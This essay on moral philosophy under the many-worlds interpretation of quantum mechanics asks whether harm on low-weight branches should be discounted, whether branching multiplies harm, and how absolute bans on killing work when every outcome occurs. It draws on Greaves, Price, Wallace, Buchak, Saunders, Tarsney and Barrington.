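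Greaves replied at a conference in 2007 that in ordinary questions of fairness, the gains and losses fall on different people, but when someone bets across branches, everyone affected is the agent. In this respect, she argued, branching is like ordinary risk. Price answers that the identity of the people affected is irrelevant to decision theory. He imagines making a choice that determines how happy each of several children will be, and then learning that he will be reincarnated as one of them. If he cared about the children equally before, the news gives him no reason to choose differently, because he already knew there would be a child with that point of view.

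Greaves has a point, because people may do things to themselves that they may not do to others. Someone can sit through a painful dental appointment to gain years without toothache, but the same person later enjoys the healthy teeth. The legless successor never enjoys anything that the other successor gains, so the usual reason for allowing people to trade off their own pains and pleasures doesn't apply. It may still matter that both were once the same person, but that doesn't compensate the one who loses.

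The axioms behind the theorem rule out preferences like Price's, and he thinks some reasonable people would reject those axioms. Suppose a parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will makes six children better off and none worse off, but many parents would think it unjust. If the seven were successors on different branches, diachronic consistency would require the parent to prefer the second will.

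Greaves had anticipated this kind of preference for an overall pattern of branches. She compares it to an arbitrary ranking of gambles in a single world, which decision theorists call irrational even if it is consistent. Price replies that in a single world only one of a gamble's outcomes will be real, so the gamble as a whole isn't a further thing to care about. In a branching universe the whole pattern is real, so someone can care about it as the parent cares about how the inheritance is divided. Price's reply seems right, and it means the theorem can't settle what people owe to each of their successors.

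### "Less of" a person

Greaves's suggestion that there is "less of" a low-weight successor builds on Vaidman's term for weight, the "measure of existence". In *Quantum Theory and Determinism* (2014), Vaidman proposes that an observer should bet on their descendants' behalf in proportion to this measure, and defends the rule by splitting larger worlds into equal ones, much as Wallace does. *Many Retrocausal Worlds* (2025) takes the term more literally, treating the measure as the amount of reality a branch occupies, and recommends indifference between branches that occupy the same amount.

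A similar argument might extend this from bets to suffering. Suppose one person is in pain on a branch of weight 0.002 and another is in equal pain on a branch of weight 0.001. A measurement unrelated to the pain could split the first branch into two of weight 0.001, each containing someone in pain. There would then be three branches of equal weight, two of them from the first branch. If the split made nothing better or worse, the pain on the first branch must have counted twice as much as the pain on the second before the split. On this view, weight generalises counting. Doubling the weight of a pain makes it worse in the same way as doubling the number of people who have it, without making it hurt any of them more.

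This argument is probably the best case for discounting harm by weight, but it assumes that suffering adds up across people, which Price questions. He also can't see why his concern for someone should depend on how much they exist rather than on whether they are real. He points out that a rule against deliberate harm doesn't depend on how many people benefit, so it would be odd if it depended on a person's degree of existence.

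As Vaidman's remark about brightness implied, people can't feel the weight of the branch they are in. In *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, Vaidman gives the example of a thinking neutron that takes two paths at once. On each path it is in some sense only half a neutron, but every measurement it made there would give the same result as for a whole one. In *Consciousness and the Quantum* (2011), the physicist Don Page gives weights to conscious experiences themselves and says that a toothache is "precisely as painful" whatever its weight.

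Someone who thinks of weight as a kind of counting can accept that it doesn't change how much a pain hurts, since one person's toothache doesn't hurt more when a second person has one too. But the second toothache matters because a second person has it, and extra weight doesn't add a person. In *All is Psi* (2016), Vaidman distinguishes the number of worlds from their weight, which he calls their measure of existence. If there were three identical Earths tomorrow, each would have a measure of 1, whereas quantum worlds can differ in measure. He adds that betting according to this measure is a postulate. Calling weight a measure of existence therefore doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to care less about a person who has little of it.

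Greaves compares asking for a reason to care more about high-weight branches to asking why anyone should care about their own future. She thinks the only answer to either question is evolutionary. Creatures that neglected their futures died out, and creatures that neglected their high-weight successors died out on the high-weight branches. In her view, people can keep caring about both without a deeper justification. But her comparison is with self-interest, and it is much less clear that a stranger's suffering should count for less because of which of our ancestors flourished. The evolutionary explanation also assumes that dying out on high-weight branches is what matters.

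### Giving every outcome the same claim

There is no definite number of branches, so the obvious alternative of giving each one equal importance fails. Price describes another option, Outcome Egalitarianism, which assigns no numbers and gives every outcome with a weight above zero the same kind of claim on the agent's attention, whether it occurs on one branch or a billion. At the clinic, "the bystander dies" and "the bystander lives" would both have a claim, and the operator couldn't dismiss the first by pointing to its weight.

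This avoids the counting problem, but it gives the operator almost no guidance. Even if the machine stays off, there are branches of tiny weight in which the operator's neurons misfire, an arm jerks onto the switch and the bystander dies. Both options therefore contain the same outcomes and differ only in the weights, which the operator can't use under Outcome Egalitarianism. Price doesn't claim to have a complete policy. He concedes that his arguments do little to fend off nihilism, the view that no way of choosing is rationally better than any other, but he thinks people who rely on weights are in no better position until they explain why weight matters.

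Papineau and Rowe (2023), in *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, illustrate Price's worry with someone who flies off for a few days on a sunny beach, knowing that a real successor will die miserably in a plane crash. They agree with Wallace that this person can adjust the utilities and keep the Born rule, and they repeat his point that no way of assigning probabilities will treat all successors equally unless people avoid every risky choice.

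Changing the utilities doesn't fully answer Price. Take the operator who would run the machine as long as the fatal branches weighed less than 1 in 100. Suppose that, after reading Price, they decide that the difference between the bystander living and dying matters 100 times as much as they had thought. Their limit falls to 1 in 10,000, so they leave the machine off. But if an engineer then reduced the weight of the fatal branches to 1 in 100,000, the operator should switch it on. The death would be as real as before but would count a hundredth as much. Price objects to making a death count in proportion to the weight of its branch, and it still does after the utilities change.

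### A hundred future Seans

A branch's weight can affect how much harm there matters without the two being strictly proportional. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of choice allows people to count bad outcomes more than in proportion to their probabilities. Sean Carroll interviewed her in episode 220 of his podcast *Mindscape*, and the transcript is on his website, Preposterous Universe.

Buchak asked Carroll to imagine a hundred possible future Seans. He could give all of them $1 million, or he could give 98 of them $1 million, one of them nothing and one of them $20 million. In ordinary decision theory each Sean has to count equally. If every extra dollar is equally valuable, the gamble is worth

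0.98 × $1 million + 0.01 × $0 + 0.01 × $20 million = $1.18 million,

so he should take it. Buchak thinks he may also reasonably put extra weight on the worst-off Sean, or on the best-off one.

In Buchak's theory, the agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. Ordinary decision theory is the special case where r(p) = p. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p², which in a fair coin toss gives the better outcome an importance of 0.5² = 0.25 and the worse outcome the remaining 0.75. Buchak used these figures in the interview to explain why most people refuse to risk losing $100 for an equal chance of winning $110.

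For the hundred Seans, the probability of getting at least $1 million is 0.99, and the probability of going up by a further $19 million is 0.01. The gamble is therefore worth

$0 + 0.99² × $1 million + 0.01² × $19 million = $982,000,

which is less than the sure million, so this agent refuses it. The same calculation shows how much each outcome counts:

| Outcome | Probability or branch weight | Importance when r(p) = p² |
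|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| $1 million | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| $20 million | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The poorest Sean counts about twice as much as his weight and the richest a hundredth as much. This is still far from Outcome Egalitarianism. With this function, a worst outcome of very small weight counts for roughly double its weight, so the death at the clinic would have an importance of about 2 in 1,000.

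An agent who values the twentieth million much less than the first could refuse the gamble without Buchak's theory, but Buchak's agent also makes choices that Wallace's axioms forbid. Suppose the agent's successors on branches of total weight 0.98 receive $1 million. The successor on the remaining 0.02 can choose between a sure $1 million and an even split between nothing and $20 million. By the same formula, the split is worth 0.25 × $20 million = $5 million, so that successor would take it, and the others don't care. Diachronic consistency then requires the original agent to allow the split. But the complete plan is the gamble worth only $982,000, so the agent would rather prevent the choice. Buchak mentioned how risk-avoidant people behave over time as an interesting argument against her view.

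Buchak left the choice up to Carroll because "only one of them will be actual". Carroll then realised that, on the many-worlds interpretation he defends, all of them would be actual if a quantum device decided who got what. He had always maintained that many-worlds makes no moral difference, but he said he might have to back down. Buchak agreed that he would face a problem of distributive justice, and said that if he thought the worst-off members of a society deserved extra weight, perhaps he should be risk-avoidant too. She suggested, as a way out, that different principles might apply because all the Seans are him, but Carroll disagreed because he considers them separate people once they exist.

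Sean Carroll later changed his mind. *Inequality Penalty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, transcribes his answer to a listener who pointed out that all the Seans would remember making the decision. Carroll now thought "strangers" was the wrong word for them and called many-worlds "just a distraction". He said that getting nothing on 1% of the branches should be analysed the same way as a 1% chance of getting nothing. He said he would probably take the gamble, and that none of his future selves would have a right to complain, since he was the one who chose.

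This defence relies on consent, so it doesn't cover the clinic's operator, because the bystander never agreed to the risk. It is also weaker for Carroll's successors than he suggests. A gambler who loses in a single world accepted the risk for money they might have won, but the Sean with nothing can say that the money went to someone else, who by Carroll's account is a separate person. Tappenden's question about the patient who ends up worse off is much the same, and Carroll's answer doesn't settle it.

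### Whether risk and inequality are the same concern

Buchak sees a connection between attitudes to risk and attitudes to inequality. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both thought people should judge a society by asking whether they would choose it without knowing who in it they would be. Harsanyi gave them an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that a society where everyone has $50 is as good as one where half have $100 and half have nothing, if money is equally valuable to all. Rawls considered only the worst-off person, so he preferred the equal society. Buchak takes a position between the two, and she uses the same mathematics for a person facing a risk as for a society distributing wealth.

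The two attitudes can still lead to different choices. Suppose the hundred-Seans gamble depends on a slip of paper sealed yesterday, with the same odds as far as Carroll knows. As with the pharmacist's unlabelled bottle, he is uncertain, but his successors will all get the same result, so there is no inequality between them. Someone who dislikes risk would refuse both this gamble and the quantum one, while someone who dislikes only inequality between branches would refuse just the quantum one.

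They also differ in what they permit. Buchak thinks a person who gives more weight to the best outcomes is as rational as one who gives more weight to the worst, because in a single world only one outcome will happen and the person can decide how to pursue their own ends. A policy of favouring the richest people in a society at the expense of the poorest would be much harder to defend. If branching turns risks into questions of distributive justice, Carroll is less free to take the gamble.

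Price's example of the seven children shows another difference. With r(p) = p², the will that leaves $1,100 to six children and $1,000 to the seventh is worth $1,000 + (6/7)² × $100, or about $1,073 per child. That is more than $1,000, so Buchak's cautious agent prefers the unequal will. An agent who follows her rule, however cautious, would never reject a change that gives some children more and the others no less, so the parent who rejects it is objecting to the inequality itself.

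This objection soon becomes extreme when applied to branches. *Inequality Penalty* describes someone who thinks it wrong to create inequality at random even when nobody ends up worse off, and who believes that all quantum outcomes are real. This person would think it wrong to toss a quantum coin and give a friend a present if it landed heads, because the friend on the tails branch would go without. The post calls the consequences "potentially paralyzing". A commenter asked why anyone should care about inequality between people who can never observe each other and don't share resources. The reply was that someone who already cares about inequality in general, and who thinks people they can never contact are just as real, ought to care about inequality between branches too.

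The commenter's doubt seems reasonable in the case of presents. Many of the usual complaints about inequality concern power, status or a share of common goods, and none of these can pass between branches. But the successor who wakes up legless can complain without comparing himself with anyone, since he would be just as badly off if the man with two legs didn't exist.

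## Whether branching multiplies the amount of harm

People who refuse to discount a victim's pain by branch weight may want to count victims instead. But if every new branch contains another person who can suffer, the number of possible victims keeps growing because branching never stops, and an act can do more harm the later it happens.

### The dentist's appointment

The forum post *Ethics in Many Worlds* uses a deliberately simple model in which every world becomes ten worlds every day. A patient can have an hour of dental work today, or wait ten days for new equipment that will halve the time. Ordinarily the patient should wait, but in the model one patient sits through the hour today, while 10 billion (10¹⁰) patients sit through half an hour each in ten days, for a total of 5 billion hours. The post concludes that the patient should go today even if the work takes all day. The same reasoning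 favors delaying pleasures, so two hours at a spa in ten days are better than five hours today.

Economists often discount future benefits, and the post describes branching as the opposite of a discount rate. Real branching happens far more often than once a day, which would make the effect larger.

Under this model, branch growth would also count heavily against the clinic's machine if its pain relief lasts only a day. People would enjoy that relief before the next split, but a bystander who dies today also loses every later day, and by the tenth day each fatal branch has become 10 billion branches without that person.

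All this assumes total consequentialism, which judges an act by the sum of the good and bad it leads to. *Ethics in Many Worlds* claims that average consequentialism, which looks at the average per person, avoids the strange results. It does so only if we average over the people who exist on each day and then add up the daily averages. The hour today then counts as an hour, and the later appointment counts as half an hour. If we instead average over everyone on all the days together, today's appointment still comes out better, because the choice of appointment doesn't affect how many people there are and we divide both totals by the same number. Since all the branches on a given day of the model have equal weight, averaging by day amounts to using branch weights.

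Alastair Wilson's *Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2013) compares extra branching to an offer from God to create copies of our solar system in distant parts of the universe. Many theories of population ethics imply that we should accept if the copies would be reasonably happy, and the same reasoning seems to apply to copies on other branches. Wilson adapts Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. In the Everettian version, people should cause as much branching as they can, even at great personal sacrifice. Wilson raises this as an objection that Everettians need to answer.

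Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Wallace for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, asked whether someone who wanted more happy people should turn on a neon light. Wallace replied, as in his case for branching indifference, that nobody can really influence the amount of branching. Wilson is less sure, because chaotic processes are one of the main sources of branching and our choices affect where they occur. He adds that people can care about things they can't control.

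### Counting heads and tails

Wallace argues that branch counting is inconsistent. Suppose someone tosses a quantum coin and counts the heads and tails branches equally, so heads has a share of 1/2. They then toss another coin only on the heads branch. There are now three branches, two of which began with heads, so the share for heads on the first toss has risen to 2/3. If these shares are probabilities, the second toss has changed the probability of the first result without providing any evidence about it. *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) concludes that this naive rule is not a coherent probability rule.

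In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Jake Khawaja accepts the argument against the naive rule but thinks it does not rule out other ways of counting. One is to divide each branch's share equally among the branches it splits into, which gives the two heads branches 1/4 each and the tails branch 1/2. Khawaja prefers to count once, when the person looks. Before looking, someone who looks after the first toss should be 1/2 confident of heads, and someone who waits until after the second should be 2/3 confident.

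Wallace's argument is less effective against the claim about harm. If the successor who got heads has a toothache, two people have it after the second toss. A total consequentialist needn't see a contradiction in that, because they already believe that branching increases the amount of toothache. But they can't adopt the rule that divides shares at each split, because under that rule each of the 10 billion dental patients has a share of one ten-billionth, and their half-hours, weighted by those shares, add up to half an hour.

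Saunders (2022), in *Branch-counting in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics*, finds a worse problem. A real measuring device records each result on a vast number of branches, which differ in irrelevant details. The number for each result depends on the device and not on the amplitudes, as long as neither amplitude is zero. If the clinic's machine works like this, cutting the weight of the fatal branches from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million wouldn't change the proportion of branches on which the bystander dies. Only a weight of exactly zero would change it, and Saunders points out that in practice many kinds of device never reach zero.

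Khawaja replies that nothing in quantum mechanics requires a person's confidence to vary smoothly with the amplitudes. Physicists already use some quantities that jump, such as one that is 1 when a system has a definite energy and 0 otherwise. That may be a fair answer to the mathematical complaint, but the operator would still have no reason to pay for a safer machine.

### Whether there is a number to count

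Wallace's other objection is that there is no fact about how many branches exist. Allori and colleagues give the example of a series of spin measurements. We could count one world for each sequence of up and down results, or also distinguish worlds by exactly when the detectors clicked. The physics doesn't determine which count is right, but the total weight of the worlds with a given result is the same either way.

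*Everett and the Born Rule* (2008) uses this objection against Everett's theory, arguing that if the theory makes the count incoherent, the obvious conclusion is that the theory is false, not that we should use weights. Saunders also finds it worrying that a theory could contain a huge number of worlds even though the number of worlds makes no sense.

Wallace illustrated this to 80,000 Hours with an imaginary stack of two-dimensional oceans where flat fish live. Each layer interacts a little with the layers next to it. A fish would spread over several layers without a sharp edge, and fish far apart in the stack would never affect each other. There would clearly be many separate things going on, but no exact number of them.

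Vagueness alone doesn't defeat the argument from growth, though. Wilson points out that someone can definitely prefer not to be bald even though baldness has borderline cases. Similarly, one situation may definitely contain more people than another even if neither contains an exact number. Khawaja argues that advice is right if it is right on every acceptable way of counting branches. If each of the dental patient's successors counts fully, today's appointment is better as long as their number more than doubles in ten days, so the patient doesn't need to know that there will be 10 billion of them.

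But the number doesn't grow in every acceptable description. Wallace told 80,000 Hours that the physics doesn't determine whether we should say there are more and more copies of him, or the same number of copies becoming more and more different. If he is right, the patient can't appeal to growth as something all the descriptions share.

### Counting slices of equal weight

Saunders proposes to keep branch counting but change which branches are counted. He picks a very small weight as a unit, divides the quantum state into branches of that weight, and counts them. For an electron with weights of 0.36 for up and 0.64 for down, a unit of 0.01 gives 36 up branches and 64 down branches. A unit of 0.0001 gives 3,600 and 6,400. The ratio stays the same and agrees with the Born rule. Saunders took the method from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1877 counted the possible states of a gas by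 dividing them into cells of equal size.

Saunders finds it plausible that we should care more about outcomes that happen on more branches. If we divide the outcomes into a million branches of equal weight, the clinic's machine produces 1,000 fatal branches and 999,000 harmless ones, so an operator who wants to count victims can still value a safer machine.

Khawaja objects that decoherence already determines what counts as a branch. Whatever limit we set on interference between branches, the resulting branch counts don't match the weights. Saunders gets his numbers by grouping parts of the state so that their weights are equal, without consistently considering how much they interfere. This is a serious objection to calling those groups branches.

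Even if Saunders is right, his method doesn't help the argument from growth. He claims only that the ratios don't depend on convention, and the number of slices depends on the unit. If we use the same unit today and in ten days, we get the same total number of slices, because the total weight is always 1. Saunders notes that longer histories allow a smaller unit and so a higher count, but the patient would then be comparing counts made with different units.

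### Worlds that diverge

On a rival view, branching doesn't create any new people. Wilson distinguishes overlapping worlds, which share the same past, from diverging worlds, whose pasts are exactly alike but separate. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) explains that if worlds diverge, there are already many observers before a measurement, each with their own measuring device. *Ethics in Many Worlds* compares this to a rope with a frayed end, whose threads were all there before they separated.

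Several people have proposed versions of this. In *Chance in the Everett interpretation* (2016), Saunders works out a reading of the mathematics on which the worlds don't overlap, and Wilson relies on it. According to *Multiplicity in Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2015), David Deutsch suggested in 1985 that there are infinitely many universes at all times and that a measurement only sorts them into groups. In *Many Discrete Worlds*, Alan McKenzie argues that the number of universes is fixed and finite, and that each possible history belongs to a huge number of identical universes, in proportion to its weight.

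If there were 10 billion worlds from the beginning, 10 billion patients would sit through the hour today, and the same number would sit through the half-hour later, so they should wait.

| How the discomfort adds up | One hour today | Half an hour in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds split and each patient counts fully | 1 hour | 5 billion hours |
| Worlds split and patients count by weight | 1 hour | Half an hour |
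| 10 billion worlds exist all along and each patient counts fully | 10 billion hours | 5 billion hours |

Wilson says the mathematics of quantum theory is compatible with both overlap and divergence, so we should choose whichever fits better with the rest of our beliefs. Divergence is therefore a weak argument that branching doesn't multiply harm. But this freedom to choose is a bigger problem for the view that branching does multiply harm, because the patient's urgent reason to go today depends entirely on overlap, which the physics doesn't require.

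Wilson also argues that other worlds are merely possible from our point of view. "Actual" works like "here", so each world is actual to the people in it. He thinks we should care only about what is actual, in which case extra branches give us no more reason to act than extra ways for a coin to land heads. He admits that this conflicts with an ethics that counts good and bad wherever they occur and, following the philosopher David Lewis, dismisses that ethics as a philosopher's invention. But the people in other worlds are no less real on his view, and someone who agrees with Price about the legless man is unlikely to care less about the man's pain after learning that it isn't "actual".

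### Two thin copies

Functionalism, the view that a mind is a pattern of processing, whatever it is made of, probably gives the best case that branching increases the amount of harm. *Ethics in Many Worlds* imagines a conscious machine built from wires and relays. An engineer splits every component in two, producing two thinner machines that each do everything the original did. If the original was conscious, both of these presumably are too. Ten rounds of splitting would produce 1,024 machines, and the post rejects as absurd the idea that the original contained 1,024 minds all along. Splitting therefore seems to have made new minds. If branches are like the thinner machines, then when a patient with a toothache branches into two copies, there are two toothaches where there was one.

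A commenter on the post preferred to count experiences by weight, partly because counting patterns without some such measure would include far too many minds. Under a complicated enough interpretation, the coffee in a mug could be running 10²³ minds. The post's author doubted that weight measures how much a pain matters, but functionalists who share that doubt need some other way to avoid counting minds in the coffee.

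In any case, functionalism may not support the view that branching multiplies harm. The post compares overlapping worlds to a dozen stacked sheets of cellophane whose identical pictures line up, and suggests that the stack might show one picture rather than twelve. If identical minds can merge like this before a split, it isn't obvious why they must count separately after a split that makes no difference to them. Wallace mentioned a Geiger counter in a distant laboratory that constantly causes branching, while the versions of him on those branches all have the same experience. If identical experiences count as one, the number of toothaches grows only when the sufferers' minds begin to differ.

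Counting states of mind isn't straightforward either. Kent notes that stray cosmic rays and other quantum effects would add small components of many different brain states to any realistic experiment.

### Kittens and unpleasant work

In an 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked Wallace whether he should do a week of unpleasant work before a week of parties, so that the parties would happen when there were more branches. "I don't think I buy it, but it makes sense," Wallace said. He argued that no version of Wiblin would enjoy the parties more. Wiblin would have a reason to wait only if he wanted more versions of himself to enjoy them, and the way people delay gratification shows that they don't care about this. Wallace said this settles the matter if ethics describes what people value. Someone who derives ethics from first principles might change their mind after learning about branching,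 but they would still need a definite number of branches.

Wiblin also asked whether the total amount of utility increases. Wallace said he didn't know what that meant unless it affected a choice. If we started measuring happiness in units a thousand times smaller, there wouldn't be a thousand times more of it. Multiplying the value of every option by the same number leaves their ranking unchanged. Wallace's answer is good when the options happen at the same time, but the dental patient is comparing options at different times, and growth multiplies only the value of the later one.

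Wallace considered a choice of this kind when he discussed kicking a kitten now or in ten minutes. If he waits, a million copies of him will each kick a kitten. He thought it made little difference whether the kick came before or after the branching, because either way he will eventually have kicked a kitten in each of a million branches. But if the worlds overlap, the early kick causes one pain, which a million kittens later remember, while the late kick causes a million pains, so the timing still matters to someone who counts pains. Wallace's answer works if the worlds diverge, since there are then a million kittens from the start. It also works if each pain is weighted by its branch's weight, since a million pains at a millionth of the weight add up to one.

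## What a ban on killing forbids when every outcome occurs

For many people, the rule against killing is about what they do, not the total amount of harm, so they may not care how harm adds up across branches. They still have a problem, because if many-worlds is true, almost anything they do kills somebody on some branch. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin said that a theory that forbids all killing has a "slightly trickier time" with this, especially if it treats killing as infinitely bad.

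Wallace replied that such theories already have this problem in a single world, where any act has some tiny chance of accidentally killing someone. He and Wiblin agreed that an agent could aim to keep the fraction of worlds in which they kill as small as is reasonable. Wallace also suggested that someone who thinks killing on a small branch is much worse than a small probability of killing could assign killing a larger negative value. He added that he isn't a professional ethicist. Moral philosophers have examined similar proposals for a single world, and most of their findings also apply to branches.

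### No killing on any branch

The strictest ban forbids any act that kills someone on any branch, which rules out driving to work as well as running the clinic's machine. It would still forbid running the machine if an engineer cut the weight of the fatal branches to one in a trillion. Deciding to leave the machine off would also violate the ban, because, as Wallace notes, neurons misfire on some branches, and on some of those the person kills someone anyway.

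Treating killing as infinitely bad makes every option equally bad if each includes killing on some branch. Any positive weight multiplied by minus infinity is minus infinity, so running the machine, leaving it off and shooting the bystander all have the same value, and the ban gives no reason to avoid any of them. Mitchell Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers an alternative on which agents first minimise their chance of killing and consult other values only to break ties. This rule distinguishes the three options, and the operator leaves the machine off. But it forbids any extra risk of killing, however small, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that people who followed it would have to stay "huddled in the corner".

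Wallace is right that none of this is new, but many-worlds does remove one excuse for taking risks. Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, mentions a rule that permits taking a risk as long as one doesn't in fact break the ban. In a single world, nobody can apply this rule in advance, though most drivers turn out to have complied with it. If many-worlds is true, drivers know before they set off that somebody dies as a result on some branch, so the rule forbids driving.

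### A limit on the weight of killing

A more practical ban forbids an act only if the branches on which it kills someone have a total weight above some limit. The machine's fatal branches have a weight of 0.001, so the operator may run it if the limit is 0.05 but not if the limit is 0.0001.

These weights have to be measured relative to the operator's present branch. That branch is already a tiny part of the whole quantum state, so if its weight counted, every murder would fall below the limit. When a listener asked whether actions become less important as the agent's branch gets thinner, Wallace told 80,000 Hours that practical questions are "just going to be renormalized", meaning that the agent can treat their present branch as having a weight of 1.

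The limit also has to apply to all the fatal branches together. Barrington imagines two commanders, Boris and Doris, who each want to test a missile. Boris's missile has a 0.004 chance of going astray and hitting a building with 100 civilians inside. Doris's has the same total chance of going astray, but with a 0.002 chance of hitting a building with 99 civilians and a 0.002 chance of hitting one with 101. A rule that ignores any outcome with a probability below 0.003 forbids Boris's test and allows Doris's. This problem would be worse with branches, because there is no correct level of detail for dividing them. Whatever the limit, the operator could describe the fatal branches so finely that each fell below it.

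Even if the limit applies to the total, someone still has to choose its value. Tarsney asks how an act could be entirely permissible at a probability of 0.27 and strictly forbidden at 0.28. He derives a limit from stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some level. In his model, breaking an absolute duty is the worst possible result, keeping one is the best, and all other results fall in between.

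In the clinic case, we can suppose that the atom decays on the same branches whether the machine is on or off. Leaving it off gives the best result on the decay branches, where the operator avoids a killing, and a mediocre one on the rest, where 10,000 people stay in pain. Running it gives the worst result on the decay branches and a good one on the rest. The branches with a good result or better have a total weight of 0.001 if the machine is left off and 0.999 if it is run, so leaving it off doesn't dominate. It would dominate if the decay branches had a weight of 0.5 or more.

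Tarsney's argument produces a threshold of 0.5 without anyone having to pick it. But he accepts that this seems much too lenient for the gravest duties, since it would let a judge ignore a 0.49 probability of punishing an innocent person. He regards it as a minimum standard of caution that other principles might add to.

Barrington proposes a stricter procedure, which he calls Filtered Maximization. The agent first scores each act for possible breaches of duty, discards those that score too badly, and only then weighs harms against benefits. In his illustration, a killing scores −10 million and the lowest acceptable average is −1,000. The clinic's machine scores 0.001 × −10 million = −10,000, so the operator can't use it no matter how many patients are waiting. A machine with a fatal weight of 1 in 100,000 would score −100 and pass, and the operator could then consider the pain relief. The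 procedure is recognisably a ban on killing, although Barrington had to choose the −1,000 threshold.

### Two permitted acts that break the limit together

Suppose the clinic has two machines, each with its own atom and its own bystander, and each kills on branches of weight 0.03. With a limit of 0.05, the operator may run either. If they run both, a bystander dies on 0.03 of the total weight because of the first machine, and on 0.03 of the remaining 0.97 because of the second alone:

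0.03 + (0.97 × 0.03) = 0.0591

So the operator may run either machine but not both. Even the original machine alone will break the limit if the clinic uses it often enough. After 51 weekly runs, the branches on which it has killed at least one person have a total weight of about 0.0497. After 52, the weight is about 0.0507, so the clinic breaks the limit at the end of its first year.

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem for a single world in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their case, two skiers on different paths down a mountain are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Someone with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. The shooter believes that they ought to kill deliberate attackers to save others, but must never kill an innocent person who happens to be a threat. They don't know whether the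 skiers realise what they are doing, so they shoot only if the probability of killing an innocent person is below some limit. If the probability that each skier is innocent is just below that limit, the shooter ought to shoot the first and ought to shoot the second, but ought not to shoot both, because the probability that at least one is innocent is above the limit.

Tarsney responds that people who accept absolute bans should judge each choice separately. They already refuse to tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, so they have no reason to add up the risks of different choices. This lets the shooter shoot both skiers, even with a single bullet, because they are still making two choices. But if the only options were to shoot both or neither, the shooter would be making one choice, and shooting would exceed the limit. Whether the shooter may kill both skiers therefore depends on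 whether they could have killed only one, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive. Similarly, the clinic's operator may use a master switch that starts both machines if each machine also has its own switch. Without the separate switches, the operator may not use the master switch, even though it would produce the same branches.

Tarsney thinks absolutists will struggle to do better. He starts from the claim that it is permissible to take a 0.01 risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If so, a thousand people may each do this for different groups, one person may do it a thousand times, and that person may take all the risks at once by pressing one button. The risks could then be correlated so that exactly ten innocent people die, and the person could learn their names. If every step is acceptable, the person may knowingly kill ten people to save 10,000.

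Some absolutists would want to stop at the step where a near-certain killing becomes a certain one. Stopping there is harder to justify if the risks are quantum, because someone was already certain to die on some branches at the first step. With a thousand independent risks, nobody dies on branches of total weight 0.00004, and correlating the risks only removes those branches.

Sergio Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, accepts that a series of permissible acts can be impermissible. He imagines taking his dog to work in a building where one colleague has an allergy that would be dangerous only if the colleague and the dog were stuck in a lift together. An occasional ride with the dog is permissible, and if the colleague were harmed, he could honestly call it a tragic coincidence. He would no longer have this excuse if he took a job as the lift operator and brought the dog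 every day. He holds that adopting a policy is a different act from taking one ride.

The clinic could say the same about a single run and a weekly programme. This seems the most sensible answer to agglomeration, though it means permissibility no longer depends on a fixed number. The excuse also sounds worse if many-worlds is true, because the operator knew before the first run that a successor would use it.

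A limit can also make the operator disagree with their own successors. Suppose two procedures both begin by killing someone on branches of weight 0.02. Later, on further branches of weight 0.04, one procedure kills someone and the other maims a hundred people. The total weights of branches with a killing are 0.06 and 0.02, so a limit of 0.05 forbids the first procedure. But for successors on branches where the first stage killed no one, the risk of killing is only 0.04 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.041, which is below the limit. They may therefore prefer the killing to the maiming, and the other successors are indifferent between the procedures. Diachronic consistency then requires the operator to choose the procedure that the limit forbids.

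Barrington discusses a one-world problem with the same numbers and isn't troubled by it, because an absolutist has to consider the whole risk to tell whether it is too large. But successors who pass the first stage in a single world know that nobody has died, whereas in a branching world somebody has died in a branch they will never see. The limit on risk doesn't settle whether they should still count that death.

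### Multiplying killing by its weight

Wallace suggests giving killing a larger disutility, which avoids the need for limits. The operator multiplies that disutility by the weight of the fatal branches. If one person's pain relief is worth 1 and a killing is worth −50 million, the machine provides 10,000 units of relief but has a weighted disutility of 0.001 × 50 million = 50,000, so the operator leaves it off.

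But with 60,000 patients the operator would switch it on, and with 60 million they would be willing to kill the bystander on every branch. Tarsney says that representing duties by finite values gives up most of what was distinctive about absolute rules. Someone who accepts a side constraint can't adopt Wallace's suggestion, though it poses no difficulty for someone who thinks killing is very bad but might be justified by a large enough benefit.

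The operator could instead cap the total value of pain relief. In Barrington's illustration, ordinary benefits are worth at most 1,000 in total, while a killing is worth −10 million. No number of patients can then justify a fatal weight above 1 in 10,000. The cap is compatible with Wallace's axioms because all the values are finite and the operator still maximises a weighted sum.

The drawback is that each extra benefit must count for less as the total approaches the cap. Barrington applies the same method to a duty to save lives, where the first life is worth 1 million and the cap is 5 million. The head of a charity about to save 5 million people can save one more by spending an extra dollar, but by then another life is worth less than the dollar.

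The proposal to minimise the fraction of worlds containing a killing fails in a different way, because it makes avoiding killings a goal. Suppose the operator could kill someone now on branches of weight 0.5, and so avoid killing someone tomorrow on branches of weight 0.9. The proposal favours killing now, because a smaller fraction of worlds would then contain a killing. Tarsney uses this kind of case to test whether a theory contains a real constraint, since a constraint forbids someone from killing even to prevent themselves from killing several more people.

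### What the operator does and intends

Tenenbaum thinks philosophers go wrong as soon as they multiply a duty by a probability. On his view, moral rules apply to intentional acts, and a change in risk changes which act someone performs. He gives three sample rules: don't kill, don't endanger anyone's life except for a very significant good, and don't impose trivial risks except for at least some small good. The rules cover different kinds of act, even if the boundaries between them are vague.

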